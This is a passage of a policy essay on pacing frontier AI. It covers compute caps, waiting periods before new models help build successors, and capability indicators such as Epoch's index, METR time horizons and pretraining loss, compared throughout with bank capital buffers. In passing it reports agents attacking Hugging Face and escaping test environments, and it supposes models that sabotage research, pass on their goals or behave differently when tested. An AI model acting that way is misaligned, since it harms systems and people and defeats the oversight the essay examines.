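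Amodei appears to prefer gates as a way of pacing the frontier, which is the fifth of his principles for legislation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes him on blocking "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security have improved to match. Amodei would also let the government stop releases, training and internal use that pose an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland, who also works at the AI Futures Project, would rather cap compute but supports giving the government this power. Lifland argues that contested judgements are unavoidable, and that it is better for the government to make them than for companies to judge their own products.

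A gate is also hard to adjust in small steps, because a model either passes or fails. An official could lower a ceiling on risk from 1% to 0.8%, but no assessor can yet tell those two levels apart.

### Thresholds that redirect compute

IFP's conditional scheme combines a gate with an input limit, because incentives would redirect compute only once automated research crossed a danger threshold. IFP sees this as a possible compromise because much of the argument about pacing is a disagreement about how far automated research will speed up AI development, and people who don't expect much acceleration can accept a limit they think will never apply. IFP also says that any measures taken now should target only work that could do serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and be worth having even if the danger proves small. They should not put cautious companies at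 a disadvantage or create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

The scheme doesn't yet specify what it would limit. IFP leaves open whether the threshold should depend on the speed of research or on the capabilities it aims at, and how much the government should influence where the compute goes. It also asks how long policymakers would have to decide if progress remained exponential, which is close to Westover's complaint about braking late. Relying on incentives could also be a weakness, since Switzerland's mortgage buffer was an incentive too and was far too small to slow the market.

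Setting up the measurement early would help with the delay. Nobody can redirect compute from risky research without knowing how much goes there, so IFP's scheme would need something like Larsen and Dean's logs before the threshold was crossed. Larsen and Dean argue that almost every form of pacing needs this kind of measurement. A company can easily evade even a safety requirement unrelated to compute by ignoring it on chips that nobody has counted.

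### Waiting before a model builds its successor

A pure speed limit, which OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023, would restrict how much more capable models could become each year. But developers don't know exactly how capable a model will be until they have trained it, so a regulator would often discover a violation only after the model existed. The current proposals instead restrict how soon developers may use a new model to help build the next one.

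Amodei's version is a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future ones. The wait would act as a throttle because a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. He describes self-improvement as a spectrum, from AI that writes routine code for filtering data to models that design their successors with no human involvement or understanding. A wait slows the whole self-improvement cycle without requiring anyone to decide how much automation is too much.

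Anthropic has started with a voluntary version. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. It also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its models against theft and improve its alignment work. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and called six weeks "very substantial" given that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

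Critics estimate that this would delay AI progress by only a few months. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The two sets of figures agree well, but their agreement is weak confirmation because both come from the AI Futures Project's modelling.

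The effect is small because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If the length of task that models can do doubles every seven months, the longest tasks a model 60 days behind can do are about 18% shorter. The total delay is still longer than the wait itself, because each generation is built with slightly weaker help and the losses accumulate.

Lifland's modelling suggests that Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is somewhat too low. Only that run was postponed, while the company's researchers kept working and the rest of its compute stayed in use. A six-week delay may therefore be a large commercial sacrifice and still barely slow research.

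A longer wait would have a larger effect. The AI Futures Project's August plan would let companies use only models that had finished training about nine months earlier, and Westover suggests six months, or a ban on using any model made after January 2026. On the same seven-month trend, the longest tasks a model nine months behind can handle are about 59% shorter. The August plan gives several reasons for such a rule. The rule matters most when progress is fastest, so sceptics who expect no explosion lose little by agreeing to it. The public would usually get a model before it began doing research inside the company. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or give its successor its own goals.

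To enforce a wait, auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible with practice. The group would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. Amodei's wait covers only work that improves capabilities, so his auditors would also have to tell safety research from capabilities research.

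His wording could also let a company avoid the wait by releasing a series of small improvements, if the wait applies only to a model with significantly greater capabilities. Lifland generously assumes in his estimates that every improvement would trigger the wait. The August rule avoids this loophole by setting a minimum age for all models, but someone would still have to decide when a model that the company keeps updating has finished training.

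### Combining a cap with a wait

elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge a cap on research compute to be about as good as a minimum age for research models, or slightly better. The difference is small enough that they would support whichever was politically easier. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic prefers to restrict the models that a company may use internally. If politics were no obstacle, elifland and romeo would do both, because the cap slows research at once while the age rule has more effect in the long run.

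The cap and the age rule would also respond differently when an authority changed them. A company can move chips from research to customers quickly, so a lower cap could take effect within days if there were enough customers to use them. An age rule is harder to tighten. If the authority lengthened the wait from 60 to 90 days, either researchers would have to stop using models between those ages, or the authority would have to exempt models already in use, and the change would have no effect until the next model arrived. Loosening the rule is riskier still, because cutting a nine-month wait to six would give researchers three months of progress in a single day. An authority would do better to shorten the wait by a few days at a time.

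## Which indicators could move the limit?

An authority that caps research compute, or makes companies wait before using new models, needs measurements to guide each change to those limits. Economists who choose indicators for bank regulators apply three tests. An indicator has to rise early enough for the response to work, which for the bank buffer means well over a year before a crisis. It has to be stable, so that officials don't raise a requirement in one quarter and lower it in the next. And people have to understand why a high reading means danger, or they will ignore it.

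An AI authority could manage with less warning than a bank regulator, since a lower compute cap could take effect within days. But there have been no AI catastrophes to study, so nobody can check how long before one an indicator would rise. Mehta's Capability Surge Index has this problem as well as a moving scale. For now, candidate indicators can only be judged on what they measure and how precisely.

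### Scores on tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. Single benchmarks wear out quickly, because a test can't separate the best models once they all answer nearly every question correctly. Epoch's method gives each model a capability C. It gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α (alpha), which is larger if the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones sharply:

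expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. A computer finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the results together, so the index can compare models that never took the same test. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150.

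At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score on Epoch AI's index, at 154, with a confidence interval of about 152 to 158. The highest score had been 132 in May 2024, so it was rising by about 14 points a year, and the interval was as wide as about six months of progress. An authority might therefore need several new models before it could be confident that the trend had changed. The index also has no fixed timetable, because each update requires a new model and enough test results.

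Epoch AI dates one clear acceleration to April 2024, when the best score began rising nearly twice as fast. Around that time companies began to rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, a measure based on the benchmark WeirdML V2 showed no such change. WeirdML V2 allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies had not been training models for those conditions. A measured speedup can therefore depend on whether the tests cover what companies have been training models to do.

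METR's time horizon is easier to understand. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays experts to do software tasks and times them. It then gives an AI agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. It traced the seven-month doubling time back to 2019 and suggested that growth might have sped up since 2024. Some recent accounts give a doubling time of four months, which would mean the horizon grows eightfold in a year rather than 3.3-fold.

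Individual estimates of METR's time horizon are very imprecise. *How to game the METR plot* cites a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The growth rate is more reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in human completion times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A systematic error in those completion times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The measure is therefore better suited to a rule based on the growth rate than to one that tightens at a fixed horizon, such as 40 hours.

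Even the growth rate of time horizons can be misleading. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI models have almost as much trouble with tasks that take people 2 minutes as with tasks that take 30. A model can therefore raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

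METR is also running out of hard tasks. When it added an early version of Mythos in May 2026, it warned that time horizon readings above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. The update included much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. METR takes at least one to two weeks to measure each time horizon, and it doesn't test every model.

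Horizons in real work may be far shorter than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have published on AI use inside their companies. For the best models of 1 September, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. The internal figures are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the extrapolated horizon is 133 and 177 times as long. The 26.7-hour figure is itself uncertain, because it converts ECI scores into horizons longer than METR's earlier tasks could measure. But even a gap one-tenth as large would matter to a regulator who treated the benchmark figure as a measure of real work.

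### Pretraining loss

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If the model assigns probability p to the correct token, its loss on that token is −ln(p). Its overall loss is the average over a large sample of text. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the overall loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

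In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published pretraining loss figures for the company's models on a fixed sample of its own code. METR's analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. These rates correspond to annual falls in perplexity of about 2% and about 14%.

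Loss is the earliest of the capability measures because a company can calculate it as soon as pretraining ends, before finishing or releasing the model. Pachocki wants developers to agree on levels of loss that they will not go below until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which presents Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

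The main problem with using loss as an indicator is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Epoch's capability scale (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). An authority that watched only loss would have missed that gain, which is more than a year's worth of progress on the scale.

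The new trend's precision is also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's sample was small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an outside body could solve this fairly easily by testing every company's models on one shared dataset. Making loss interpretable would be harder, since nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

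### How much of the research AI does

The most direct sign of recursive self-improvement would be how far AI has automated AI research. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides that research into over sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one on a scale from 0 to 5. The ratings are Epoch's own judgements, and Epoch calls the work a first version.

Such ratings would need to be very precise, as a simple calculation shows. If AI does a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. That is twice as fast if AI does half the work, 10 times if it does 90% and 100 times if it does 99%. The real speedup would be smaller, because AI takes time and experiments have to wait for chips. Still, the last few tasks matter more than all the earlier ones, and an average of sixty ratings would hardly move as AI mastered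 those last few.

An alternative is to measure the effect on progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR spent months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone. Progress at the low end of METR's range would be only a little faster than before, while at the high end safety testers would have four months to do what used to take a year.

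Outsiders can't check this estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. An authority with a legal right to the data could repeat the exercise every quarter and at least publish a consistent series.

A third approach is to give AI a real research problem. In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* described an attempt to have models invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method. The test is unusually direct but hard to repeat, because each fair run would need a new discovery that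 had not yet reached the models' training data.

### Chips, accidents and repairs

Total computing capacity is the steadiest of the candidate indicators. Epoch AI estimates from data through mid-2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024, or growing 2.5-fold a year. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Companies have to buy chips before they can use them, so an authority tracking this figure would get some warning of what companies could do. It would learn little about what they are doing, because the same chips can serve customers or train a successor model. An authority that relied on this measure would have seen a slowdown between 2023 and 2026.

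A count of serious incidents is a poor indicator, even though such incidents are the most persuasive evidence of danger. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported similar but less complex cases, as IFP notes. The cluster could mean that models had become more dangerous, that companies were running many more agents, or that people had started looking. To tell these explanations apart, an authority would need the number of incidents per million hours of agents' work, sorted by severity, and nobody publishes that. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the state will publish only an annual summary, starting in 2027.

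Measures of defence have a similar problem. By mid-November, more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026, over twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Finding flaws helps defenders if somebody repairs them before attackers exploit them. Attackers have continued to exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, so the number they exploit has roughly doubled.

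The number of software flaws repaired is a better measure of readiness than the number discovered. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. About 4% had therefore been fixed, although some of the reports were probably too recent for anyone to have acted on them. The median time from report to repair, for serious flaws in widely used software, would be a fairer measure. It is easy to understand, and an authority could update it every month. It covers only cybersecurity, so an authority would need other measures for biological threats and for companies' control of their own models.

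### Why the 2026 readings disagree

Recent measures of AI progress differ, but they can all be correct. As of August, Epoch's index showed no recent speedup. Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, and OpenAI's loss began falling seven times faster. The models in Epoch's October experiment did poorly at inventing a training method.

One reason is that the measures cover different models. Mowshowitz points out that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. Anthropic's version of the index adds its unreleased models, which raises the estimated speedup to about 1.9 times.

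The best score in the industry can also fail to show a change at one company. In a note added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's pace of progress on the index roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Suppose the leading company has a score of 150 and gains 15 points a year (invented numbers). A rival 5 points behind doubles its pace from 10 points a year to 20. It takes a year to catch up, during which the best score still rises by 15 points. Once the rival takes the lead, the best score rises by 20 points a year, only a third faster.

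Loss measures only the progress that comes from pretraining, which had been contributing very little. Mowshowitz notes that there was little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, so OpenAI's gains over that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. A sevenfold increase in pretraining's contribution could therefore speed up total progress by much less than sevenfold. Suppose pretraining had been adding 2 points a year to a model's score and later training 13. If pretraining's contribution rose to 14 and later training's stayed the same, total progress would be 1.8 times as fast. If later training's contribution fell to 3 at the same time, the total would rise only from 15 to 17 points a year.

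Three METR researchers proposed another explanation on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Their hypothesis is that models differ in how well they use extra output. Loss measures a model's immediate guess at the next token, while most benchmarks let it write at length before answering, so a model's loss could improve a great deal and its benchmark scores much less.

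The October experiment fits as well, because AI can speed up research without having the best ideas, by writing the code and running the experiments while people choose what to try. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most benchmarks of AI research cover narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check.

The readings don't show why progress sped up, which matters for setting a limit. METR thinks AI itself is the main cause at Anthropic, in which case faster progress could lead to further acceleration. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic has had the same one-off boost from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had earlier. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gives a similarly mundane explanation of OpenAI's loss, saying that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years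 of accumulated research at once. The rate of growth should keep rising if METR is right, but settle at its new level if these other explanations are. Another two or three generations of models would probably show which, but an authority would have to set the limit before then.

### What should tighten the limit, and what should loosen it

Some indicators measure how fast models are improving, some how dangerous they already are, and some how well society could cope. A throttle needs all of these, but for different decisions:

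| Indicator | Measures | Reason to tighten? | Reason to loosen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, time horizons, pretraining loss | Speed | Yes, in small steps | Only to correct a false alarm |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Speed and danger | Yes, in larger steps near full automation | No |
| Total computing capacity | Potential speed | Only alongside other evidence | No |
| Serious incidents | Danger | Yes, at once | No |
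| Repair times, tests of companies' monitoring | Readiness | Yes, if they get worse | Yes |

Speed measures give the earliest warning, but they are ambiguous, as the 2026 readings show. An authority could reasonably respond to them with small, easily reversed steps, and only when at least two of them accelerate. Under that rule, OpenAI's loss and Anthropic's index would have justified a slight tightening this year despite Epoch's flat trend. A fair objection is that, with enough indicators, two will always be accelerating. The authority would therefore have to name its indicators in advance and prefer ones that draw on different data.

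A serious incident justifies a larger and faster response, because it is evidence about what models have done rather than a forecast. A year without incidents doesn't justify a similar loosening of the limit, because it might mean that models are safe, but it might also mean that the limit is working or that nobody has noticed the failures.

Slower progress is also a poor reason to loosen the limit, since the models that arrived during the surge still exist, unless the apparent surge never happened, for example because a company had changed how it divides text into tokens. Otherwise, the case for loosening should rest on readiness. Companies might show that their monitors catch agents that testers have told to misbehave, or software maintainers might repair serious flaws faster. Pachocki's proposal takes this approach.

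Opponents of pacing could object that this makes the limit depend on other people's delays. A developer can't make a hospital update its software, and society might never be ready enough. It would help to publish the milestones in advance and to choose ones that developers can influence, for instance by paying for repairs. Defenders might also need better models, in which case a tight limit would delay the progress required to loosen it. At the moment that seems unlikely in cybersecurity, where existing models find flaws much faster than people fix them. This second objection would become strong if a new model could reliably write and test the repairs and current ones could not.

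## What if the indicators are wrong or gamed?

An authority that acts on a wrong reading may slow useful work needlessly, or leave a limit too loose while danger grows. Economists have found that the credit-to-GDP gap would have misled bank regulators fairly often.

### Errors in the credit gap

In *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*, Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) calculated the American gap twice for each quarter from 1980 to 2010, once with only the data up to that quarter, as a regulator would have had to do, and once with all the data up to the end of 2010. With the Basel Committee's filter, the differences between the two results had a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for the gap itself. With several other methods of estimating the trend, the differences were larger than the gap. In 27% of quarters, one calculation put credit above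 its trend and the other put it below.

Corrections to the credit and GDP figures explain very little of this. The main problem is that the trend line is unreliable at its end. In the middle of a series, the trend is estimated from data on both sides, but at the latest quarter it can be estimated only from past data, so each new quarter can change its slope.

Most of the errors were false alarms. Of the quarters when the real-time gap was in the top tenth of its readings so far, only 40% were in the top tenth when the gap was recalculated later. Misses were rare, since the real-time gap had flagged 91% of the quarters that the later calculation put in the top tenth.

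Edge and Meisenzahl then estimated how much bank lending would have fallen if regulators had responded to two of the false alarms with a 2% buffer. In late 2001, banks would have been $24 billion short of capital and would have cut lending by $45 billion to $141 billion. The higher figure assumes that banks also rebuilt a safety margin of their own. In mid-2003, the cut would have been $53 billion to $162 billion. The first alarm came just as a recession was ending. At the top of the range, bank lending would have shrunk over the next year much as it did in the credit crunches after the recessions of 1990–91 and 2007–09.

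The 2003 alarm is easier to defend than these figures suggest. It counts as false because credit in 2003 looks normal against a trend calculated in 2010, but the boom that followed the alarm raised that trend. Banks that had started building capital in 2003 would have been better prepared for 2007. Edge and Meisenzahl show that a regulator can't know the gap precisely, but they did not try to estimate such benefits, so their results don't show that tightening in 2003 would have been a mistake.

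Repullo and Saurina (2011), in *The Countercyclical Capital Buffer of Basel III*, object that a regulator who followed the credit-to-GDP gap mechanically would tend to tighten in downturns. One reason is that borrowers draw on their credit lines when sales fall. In six of the seven large economies they examined, the gap was negatively correlated with economic growth between 1986 and 2009. The correlation was −0.58 in Britain but averaged only −0.21 across all seven, and the American figure changed sign when they used a different measure of credit, so the tendency is weak outside Britain.

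AI indicators that are ratios could have the same fault. Suppose a company uses 15% of its active compute for capabilities research and the rest for customers. If customers cut their use by a fifth and the spare chips sit idle, research rises to 18% of active compute, even though the company is doing no more research.

### The dispute over the filter

The econometrician James Hamilton rejects the Basel Committee's filter altogether. In *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter* (2016), he shows that it creates cycles where none exist. For example, quarterly changes in share prices and consumer spending are very hard to predict from their own past, but after filtering, both series seem to follow regular cycles and even to predict each other. The one-sided version, which uses only past data, has another flaw. Its trend rises in expansions and falls in recessions, so in early 2009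 it would have treated much of the crash in share prices as permanent.

Hamilton proposes instead to forecast each value from data some years older and to treat the gap between the value and the forecast as the cycle. In a comment on Hamilton's paper, also titled *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, Moura replies that this method also creates patterns of its own and depends on an arbitrary choice of how far ahead to forecast.

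*Why you should use the Hodrick-Prescott filter* (Drehmann and Yetman, 2018) accepts Hamilton's criticisms in principle but argues that regulators should care about which measure best predicts crises. It compares several measures using data covering 42 economies and 34 crises. Each measure's score is the probability that it is higher in a quarter shortly before a crisis than in an ordinary quarter, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. One year before a crisis, the Basel gap scored 0.76, five-year growth in the credit ratio scored 0.74, and Hamilton's forecasting method scored 0.64.

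Hamilton and Leff (2020), in *Measuring the Credit Gap*, blame the low score on a shortage of data. The first American forecast in the test had to estimate five coefficients from 18 quarters of data, when they would want about 40 years. They also found that the Basel filter's smoothing setting is so high that the filter draws almost a straight line, and that an ordinary straight line predicts crises slightly better, if anything. They object, too, that researchers chose the Basel version partly because it fit past crises.

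The elaborate filter did little better than a simple growth rate. That is useful for an AI authority, because the public can understand "capabilities grew twice as fast as last year" much more easily than a deviation from a filtered trend. A simple measure can also stop working, however. Five-year growth in real credit per person was a good predictor of crises before 2000, but Drehmann and Yetman generally couldn't distinguish it from a useless indicator in later data.

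### When a boom becomes the trend

If a boom lasts long enough, a trend fitted to recent data rises to match it. Lof and Jylhä, finance researchers at Aalto University, found that the Basel gap is nearly equivalent to the change in the credit ratio over the past four years. Suppose private credit climbs steadily from 100% to 160% of GDP over ten years and then stays there. The four-year change is 24 percentage points at the end of the climb and zero four years later. By then the warning has disappeared, although borrowers still owe as much relative to GDP as they did at the peak.

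After a bust, the credit-to-GDP gap is too low, as it was after 2008. Galan, in *Measuring credit-to-gdp gaps. The hodrick-prescott filter revisited*, finds that the large negative gaps misrepresent where many countries are in the financial cycle. According to Miettinen and Nier, officials felt unable to raise their buffers while the gap was deeply negative.

The same thing could happen with AI, only faster. Suppose a capability index has been rising by 10 points a year and speeds up to 20, and the authority compares each year's gain with the average of the latest three years. The gain is 6.7 points above the average in the first fast year, 3.3 points above in the second, and equal to it in the third. By the third year the authority would see nothing unusual, even though models were still improving twice as fast as before. If the pace then dropped to 14 points a year, progress would look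 slow, and companies could argue for a looser limit.

With a shorter comparison period, a surge in AI progress starts to look normal sooner. Mehta suggests matching the reference window for an AI buffer to the time capabilities take to double, from weeks to a few quarters. This is sensible for detecting a surge quickly, but if officials also used such a short window to define normal progress, a surge would count as normal within a year.

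An authority can avoid the problem by fixing its reference pace in advance, for instance at 10 index points a year, and changing it only by a public decision. The fact that companies have already reached a faster pace is no evidence that that pace is safe.

### Choosing the trigger

Even a good indicator needs a trigger level. A lower level catches more dangerous periods but causes more false alarms, and how many false alarms are tolerable depends on how rare the danger is.

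Suppose 5% of quarters are dangerous, and a signal goes off in 80% of the dangerous quarters and 20% of the ordinary ones. Over 1,000 quarters, it would go off in 40 of the 50 dangerous quarters and 190 of the 950 ordinary ones. Only 40 of the 230 alarms, or about 17%, would be correct. The signal would still sound impressive if its designers reported only that it catches 80% of dangerous quarters.

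That doesn't make the signal useless. Economists choose a trigger by minimising a loss function, which adds up the cost of both mistakes:

expected loss per quarter = M × p × (1 − h) + F × (1 − p) × f

Here p is the share of quarters that are dangerous, h is the share of dangerous quarters the signal catches, and f is the share of ordinary quarters with a false alarm. M is the harm from missing a dangerous quarter, and F is the harm from tightening needlessly. Raising the trigger lowers both h and f.

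The table compares the signal above with a higher trigger that catches half the dangerous quarters and has a 4% false-alarm rate. It also includes the two policies that ignore the signal. All the numbers are invented and are based on the assumption that tightening in time prevents the harm.

| Policy | Dangerous quarters missed, per 1,000 | Needless tightening, per 1,000 | Best choice if a miss costs |
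|---|---|---|---|
| Never tighten | 50 | 0 | Less than 1.5 times a false alarm |
| High trigger | 25 | 38 | 1.5 to 10 times |
| Low trigger | 10 | 190 | 10 to 76 times |
| Always keep the limit tight | 0 | 950 | More than 76 times |

Someone who thinks a missed warning could lead to human extinction will put the ratio far above 76, and should want a tight limit whatever the indicator shows. Someone who thinks the main effect of delay is to postpone cures may put it below 1.5, and would never tighten. The indicator helps only people whose ratio falls between 1.5 and 76. A better indicator, which caught 95% of the dangerous quarters with 5% false alarms, would be worth following over a wider range, from 1 to 361.

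Bank regulators can at least estimate h and f from past crises, though not very precisely. If a signal caught eight crises out of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. More data doesn't always settle how to calibrate a signal. *On the long-run calibration of the credit-to-GDP gap*, from the Bank of Finland, covers almost 150 years and 15 countries, and finds that the best smoothing setting is much lower than the one the Basel Committee chose.

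No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate h. The value of p is almost as uncertain. About 16 quarters have passed without a catastrophe since the launch of ChatGPT began the current boom. If the chance of a catastrophe was the same in every quarter, that record is reasonably consistent with any value of p up to about 17%. The signal in the example would be correct 45% of the time if p were 17%, but only 0.4% of the time if p were 0.1%.

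If officials tightened the limit and prevented a disaster, the warning would look like a false alarm, which would make the indicator's track record harder to interpret. Officials could calibrate the indicator on smaller events, such as agents escaping from test environments, because these happen often enough to show how well it predicts them. They would still have to guess whether it predicted anything worse.

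### How companies could game the measurements

Regulation gives companies a reason to distort whatever the regulator measures. Large banks are allowed to use their own models to calculate risk weights, and Mehta points out that they have exploited this by choosing favourable assumptions. The Basel Committee responded in 2017 with an output floor, under which the risk-weighted assets a bank calculates with its own models can't be less than 72.5% of the figure from the standard method.

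Suppose the standard method gives a bank 400 billion of risk-weighted assets and its own models give 240 billion. The floor is 290 billion, so the bank must use that figure. With a capital requirement of 10%, it needs 29 billion of capital instead of 24 billion. That is still 11 billion less than the standard method would require, so the floor limits the benefit of gaming without removing it.

Internal models can also mislead when nobody is cheating. Repullo and Saurina cite an estimate that capital requirements for loans to Spanish companies, if based on such models, would have been 11.9% in the recession year of 1993 and only 7.6% in 2006, shortly before the crash.

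AI companies want high test scores because they attract customers and investors. A company can raise its scores by training on problems that resemble the test, which would make progress look faster to a regulator than it was. A throttle would also give companies a reason to score low. A company that expected a tighter limit after a big improvement could give its model less time or fewer tools during the test, or submit a weaker version. For released models, the two motives partly cancel out, because a company would find it awkward to advertise a breakthrough to customers while reporting a minor update to the regulator. This check doesn't apply to models that a company keeps for internal use.

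Even if companies are honest, old tests can hide progress once models score near the top of the scale. On the kind of curve that Epoch AI uses to combine benchmarks, a gain in capability that raises a score from 50% to 73% would raise a score of 95% only to 98%. A regulator watching only that test would think progress had nearly stopped, and might loosen the limit.

Companies could also relabel capabilities research as safety work or customer service. For an indicator of growth, a constant error is less harmful than a changing one. If a company always mislabels a fifth of its capabilities research, the regulator underestimates the amount but gets the growth rate right. If the mislabelled share rises from 20% to 40% while the research grows by a third, the reported amount doesn't change. Auditors should therefore keep definitions fixed from year to year and, when they have to change one, recalculate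 the earlier figures.

Models may also perform differently when they recognise a test, which adds to the uncertainty of any single result.

### Which remedies would help?

Using several indicators can make alarms more reliable. Suppose the authority has two signals like the one above, each of which catches 80% of dangerous quarters and gives a false alarm in 20% of safe ones, and their errors are unrelated. If the authority tightens only when both go off, it catches 32 of the 50 dangerous quarters and has 38 false alarms, so 46% of its alarms are correct instead of 17%. However, it misses 18 dangerous quarters instead of 10.

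Errors in AI indicators are often correlated, because most of the indicators measure the same few companies' models, and one new training technique can raise the scores on a dozen benchmarks at once. Adding a second benchmark therefore helps very little. Pairing a capability test with audited compute figures would work better than using two benchmarks.

Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for companies to train their models for them. An authority could give each model a public test and a secret one of similar difficulty. If a company's scores rose much faster on the public test, that would suggest it had been training for that test. But a company that runs the model on its own computers can record the secret questions, so the authority would have to keep replacing them, and outsiders couldn't check whether the new ones were equally hard. Secret questions also don't stop a company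 from deliberately submitting a weak model.

Mehta proposes an equivalent of the output floor for the ECAR score, the estimate of how much damage a misbehaving model could do. Any trained evaluator would be able to score a model's autonomy and reach using written rules, and the result would limit how far a company's own estimate could fall. The same approach would suit a cap on research compute. Suppose a company classifies 12% of its compute as capabilities research, while a crude standard rule that counts every job from its research teams gives 30%. With a floor set at 72.5% of the standard figure, the regulator would use 21.75%, putting the company over a 15% cap. This would be unfair if the teams were working mostly on safety. A lower floor would reduce the unfairness but leave more room for gaming, and there is no data yet for choosing the right level.

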